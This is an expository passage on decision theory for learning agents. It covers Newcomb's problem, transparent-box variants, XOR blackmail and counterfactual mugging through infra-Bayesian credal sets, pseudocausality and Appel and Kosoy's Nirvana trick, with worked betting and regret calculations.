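Under both hypotheses, an agent that always takes only B finds it full every time, and an agent that always takes both boxes finds B empty every time. P and C therefore give the same distribution of histories for either agent, so no test can distinguish them, just as no test could distinguish H from the truth while the agent pulled only A.

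Now suppose the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. Under P, B is full half the time, whatever the coin shows. Under C, its contents always match the choice. A bettor against P can use a payoff of 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, which is fair because P gives each a probability of ½. If C is true, the bettor's wealth doubles every round and first exceeds 20 in the fifth, when it reaches 32. If P is true, the bettor goes broke at the first mismatch, which takes two rounds on average. That mismatch also refutes C at every significance level, since C gives it probability zero.

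For other values of p, the payoffs are 1/p if the agent takes B alone and finds it full, and 1/(1 − p) if it takes both and finds B empty. If C is true, log-wealth then grows per round by

p ln(1/p) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − p))

which is the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The rate is 0.69 nats for a fair coin, 0.056 for p = 0.99, and zero for an agent that never varies. At p = 0.99, the bettor waits about 95 rounds on average to reach 20.

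The bettor also has to know p. In earlier games, the policy cancelled out of the bettor's wealth, but here the fair odds on a full box depend on it. Suppose the agent claims to toss a fair coin but really takes B alone with probability 0.9. If P is true, choice and contents match with probability 0.82, so a bettor who uses the payoffs 2 and 0 has an expected payoff of 1.64 and could easily reject P.

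The test also needs a coin that the predictor can't foresee. If the agent uses a computer's random-number generator and the predictor knows its starting value, the predictor can fill B exactly when the agent is about to take B alone. The bettor then correctly refutes P, because this predictor knows more than p. But the bettor can't tell whether the predictor foresaw each choice or a machine filled the box just after the agent chose. Both possibilities fit C, which is an ordinary hypothesis about a reactive environment.

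A player who meets the predictor only once can't run this test and has to rely on prior beliefs about what the predictor knows. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, considers a player who believes that the predictor applies Bayes' rule to all the player's data and possibly more. Hoang proves that whether taking B alone is the better strategy depends on the player's prior about the additional data.

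An agent that wants money has little reason to find out whether P or C is true. Under both, its expected reward per round is

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

so the best policy is always to take B alone. Tossing a coin instead loses $499,500 a round.

The difference matters to an agent that learns by comparing actions. If P is true and p is 0.99, the agent earns an average of $991,000 when it takes both boxes and $990,000 when it takes B alone, so it might conclude that it should take both more often. But if doing so lowers p to 0.01, the averages fall to $11,000 and $10,000. Taking both is still $1,000 better in any given round, but the agent now earns about $980,000 less per round than it did before. In such an environment, the agent has to compare whole policies.

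### A credal set for each policy

An ordinary hypothesis cannot express P because it does not take p as an input. A policy-dependent hypothesis Θ assigns to each policy π a credal set Θ(π) of distributions over whole histories. Under P, the set for the coin-tossing policy contains one distribution, in which the four combinations of choice and contents are equally likely in every round.

A bettor who knows the agent's policy π bets only against the members of Θ(π), by the usual rule for credal sets, and Ville's inequality still holds. The evidence bears directly only on Θ(π), so the agent can learn about other policies only if the hypothesis links them to its own.

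Appel and Kosoy develop such hypotheses in an earlier post, *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*. One of their conditions is that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. This allows a predictor that fills B only if the agent will take B alone for the next 100 rounds, but excludes one that fills B only if the agent will do so forever. They use the condition to prove that a best policy exists.

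The sets are useful because an agent usually can't describe its predictor exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that if a predictor called Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

The post illustrates the danger with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability ½. Omega knows the answers and how Bob will reply, and chooses which question to ask. Bob may refuse to bet, but if he bets, he wins $1.10 for a correct reply and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his reply doesn't influence the right answer, so he expects to gain $0.05 a round and bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, so Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which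 has probability ¼. He loses an average of $0.475 a round.

Ingrid's credal set allows for any rule Omega might use to choose the question. Every way of betting has a negative expected gain under some member of the set, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing.

Bob's mistake is easy to refute in a repeated game. A bettor whose wealth is multiplied by 1.5 after each wrong reply and by 0.5 after each right one gains an average of 0.13 nats a round, and typically reaches a wealth of 20 in about 23 rounds. Bob could also do better than Ingrid by hearing the question and then tossing a coin that Omega can't foresee. He would be right half the time and would actually gain an average of $0.05 a round.

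### Pseudocausality

Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis pseudocausal if it meets the following condition, stated for policies that don't randomise. Suppose the hypothesis allows a distribution m for policy π, and another policy π′ could produce every history that has positive probability under m. Then the hypothesis must allow m for π′ too. In symbols,

if m ∈ Θ(π) and π′ agrees with π on every history that can occur under m, then m ∈ Θ(π′)

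The two policies differ only in situations that never arise under m, so if Nature can respond to π with m, it can respond to π′ in the same way. (In the post, the members of Θ(π) may also carry a scale and an offset, like the evaluators in Aryal and colleagues' agent, but the condition has the same form.)

Newcomb's problem meets the condition. The agent always has to choose between taking box B alone and taking both boxes, so neither policy can produce the other's history.

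A variant with two transparent boxes fails. The agent sees whether B is full before it chooses, and a perfect predictor fills B exactly when the agent would take B alone if it saw B full. Under a modest policy, the agent takes B alone if it is full and both boxes if B is empty. Under a greedy policy, it takes both either way. According to the hypothesis, the modest agent finds B full and gets $1 million, while the greedy agent finds it empty and gets $1,000.

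The greedy agent's history is "B empty, both taken". A modest agent would also take both boxes if it found B empty, so pseudocausality requires the hypothesis to allow this history for that agent too. The perfect-predictor hypothesis excludes it for the modest agent, because what an agent sees under that hypothesis depends on what it would do with a full box, even if it never sees one.

Nobody can refute such a claim from the history alone. Suppose the predictor is a fraud who always leaves B empty, and a modest agent plays a thousand rounds, finding B empty and taking both boxes each time. If the agent were greedy, this history would have probability 1 under the perfect-predictor hypothesis, so a bettor who doesn't know the agent's policy can't safely bet against that hypothesis. To refute it, the bettor would need to know what the agent would have done if B had been full, which never happened.

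Records that include full boxes have the same weakness. Suppose a coin toss decides whether B is filled, and all the agents are modest. They always take B alone when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. A perfect predictor facing a mixture of modest and greedy agents would produce the same kind of record.

A small error rate removes the problem. If the predictor mistakenly fills B for greedy agents with probability 0.01, a greedy agent will sometimes see a full box and take both, which a modest agent would never do. The agent's actions then eventually reveal its policy, and the hypothesis becomes pseudocausal.

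### Infinite reward for a wrong prediction

Appel and Kosoy's Nirvana trick, which works only for pseudocausal hypotheses, turns a policy-dependent hypothesis into a set of ordinary environments. Each environment has a fixed prediction of the agent's actions built in, and Nature chooses among the environments. If the agent acts against the prediction, it receives an infinite reward and the history ends.

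For the original Newcomb's problem, there are two environments:

| Agent's policy | Environment that predicts "B alone" | Environment that predicts "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nature minimises the agent's reward, so it always chooses the environment with the correct prediction. An agent that picks the policy with the best worst case, as in robust bandits, takes only B. It doesn't expect or pursue the infinite reward, because the theory requires that Nature can avoid giving it, whatever the agent does.

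A finite penalty for Nature may be too small. In a single round of the transparent boxes with an error rate of 0.01, if Nature wrongly treats a modest agent as greedy, the agent gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and exposes the mistake with probability 0.01. The agent's reward for exposing the mistake would have to be about $100 million to stop Nature from making it.

When the predictor is perfect, even an infinite reward doesn't work. Nature can choose the environment that predicts greed, where B is empty. The modest agent then takes both boxes as predicted, so nothing contradicts the prediction. The modest and greedy policies therefore both have a worst case of $1,000.

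*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that adding the infinite reward turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent set of ordinary environments, and that removing it gives back the original hypothesis. For hypotheses that aren't pseudocausal, Appel and Kosoy add an infinitely small probability of meeting the full box, so that Nature still has to avoid the false prediction. Alternatively, the agent can work directly with the sets Θ(π) instead of environments.

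A perfect predictor causes no trouble when the agent's threat is about what it will do in a bad situation. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the transparent box B empty exactly when it expects the agent to take both boxes on finding B empty. The best policy is to take only B if it is empty, and get nothing, but take both boxes if B is full. The predictor then fills B and the agent gets $1,001,000. If Nature wrongly predicts that the agent will take both boxes when B is empty, it has to show the agent an empty B, and the agent immediately refutes the prediction by taking only B. In the version that fails, the wrong prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could prove the prediction wrong.

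### Lost probability

The online sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* later treated these problems without infinite rewards. In its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, Nature chooses contributions, which are like probability distributions except that they may sum to less than 1, with the remainder being the probability of a logical contradiction. Nature predicts the agent's policy at the start of each episode, and any branch in which the agent acts against the prediction gets probability 0. The agent minimises its worst-case expected loss, and a branch with probability 0 adds nothing to that loss, so Nature again gains nothing from a wrong prediction.

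The post works through a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has termites with probability 0.01, and they would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who pays gets the letter only when there are no termites, and loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An owner who refuses gets it only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average.

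Nature could falsely predict that the refusing owner will pay. With probability 0.99 there are then no termites and the letter arrives, but the owner refuses and the branch disappears. The remaining branch has probability 0.01 and a loss of $1 million, so the expected loss is again $10,000. The owner's loss is no higher under the false prediction, and refusing is the best policy.

The post's main theorem uses a second version of pseudocausality, which concerns the problem rather than the hypothesis. The problem must have a best policy π\* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with π\* is equally good. Under this condition, the lowest worst-case loss achievable in the model approaches the lowest loss achievable in the problem as the agent plays more episodes. A policy that is optimal for the model in the limit is also optimal for the problem. A learning agent that considers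 the model of Newcomb's problem must therefore come to take only B to have low regret.

The transparent boxes with an error rate of 0.01 show why the theorem needs many episodes. In a single round, the modest and greedy policies have the same worst case. If Nature wrongly treats a modest agent as greedy for m rounds, the probability that no contradiction arises is 0.99ᵐ, and Nature's expected gain is about m × 0.99ᵐ million dollars. That gain peaks at about $37 million, when m is about 100. The peak doesn't grow with the length of the game, so the average loss per round from false predictions tends to zero as the game gets longer. A greedy agent never contradicts the prediction that it is greedy, and keeps earning about $1,000 in 99 rounds out of 100.

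### Choices that depend on branches the agent has not reached

Some decision theorists hold that an agent should let its choice depend on situations it knows it isn't in. Their best-known example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing.

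The argument for paying compares policies by their average payoff. An agent that pays expects ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 a round, and one that refuses expects $0. Anyone who could choose a policy before the toss would choose to pay, and defenders of this view see no good reason to abandon that policy because of how the coin landed. Updateless decision theory makes this a general rule, so the agent always follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything.

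The infra-Bayesian agent also pays, and the model of the problem is pseudocausal. In a given round, the agent may not reach the branch that affects its reward, but that branch has probability ½, so a false prediction would be detected half the time. The table gives the average result per round for the three puzzles.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both: $1,000 | take B alone: $1,000,000 | take B alone: $1,000,000 |
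| XOR blackmail | refuse: −$10,000 | pay: −$10,990 | refuse: −$10,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse: $0 | refuse: $0 | pay: $4,950 |

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy claimed that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this sort. The transparent boxes with a perfect predictor are an exception. Functional decision theory recommends taking only box B when it is full, because under that theory the agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs it, including in the predictor's head. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* accepts that functional decision theory gives the best recommendation in all the paper's examples, and describes the infra-Bayesian theory as an approximation to it that a learning agent can run.

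The results in the table also assume the agent already has the right model of the problem. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls this "cheating, in a sense", and says the more interesting question is whether an agent could learn the model by facing the problem repeatedly.

In counterfactual mugging, a bettor could refute the claim that the predictor hands over $10,000 after half of all tails, whatever the agent would have done. Suppose that before each toss the agent uses a private coin to decide whether it will pay if asked, and tells the bettor its decision. If the predictor rewards only agents that would have paid, the bettor's wealth doubles with each tails and passes 20 after the fifth, in about ten rounds. The bettor can check the agent's reports whenever the predictor's coin lands heads, because the agent then either pays or refuses.

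With a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, the same bettor would have to trust the agent. An agent that finds B empty can only report that it would have taken B alone if B had been full, and nothing it does with an empty box can confirm the report. Believers in the predictor can point out that modest agents leave with $1 million and greedy ones with $1,000, but that would be good evidence only from someone who had read the agents' programs and knew which were modest.
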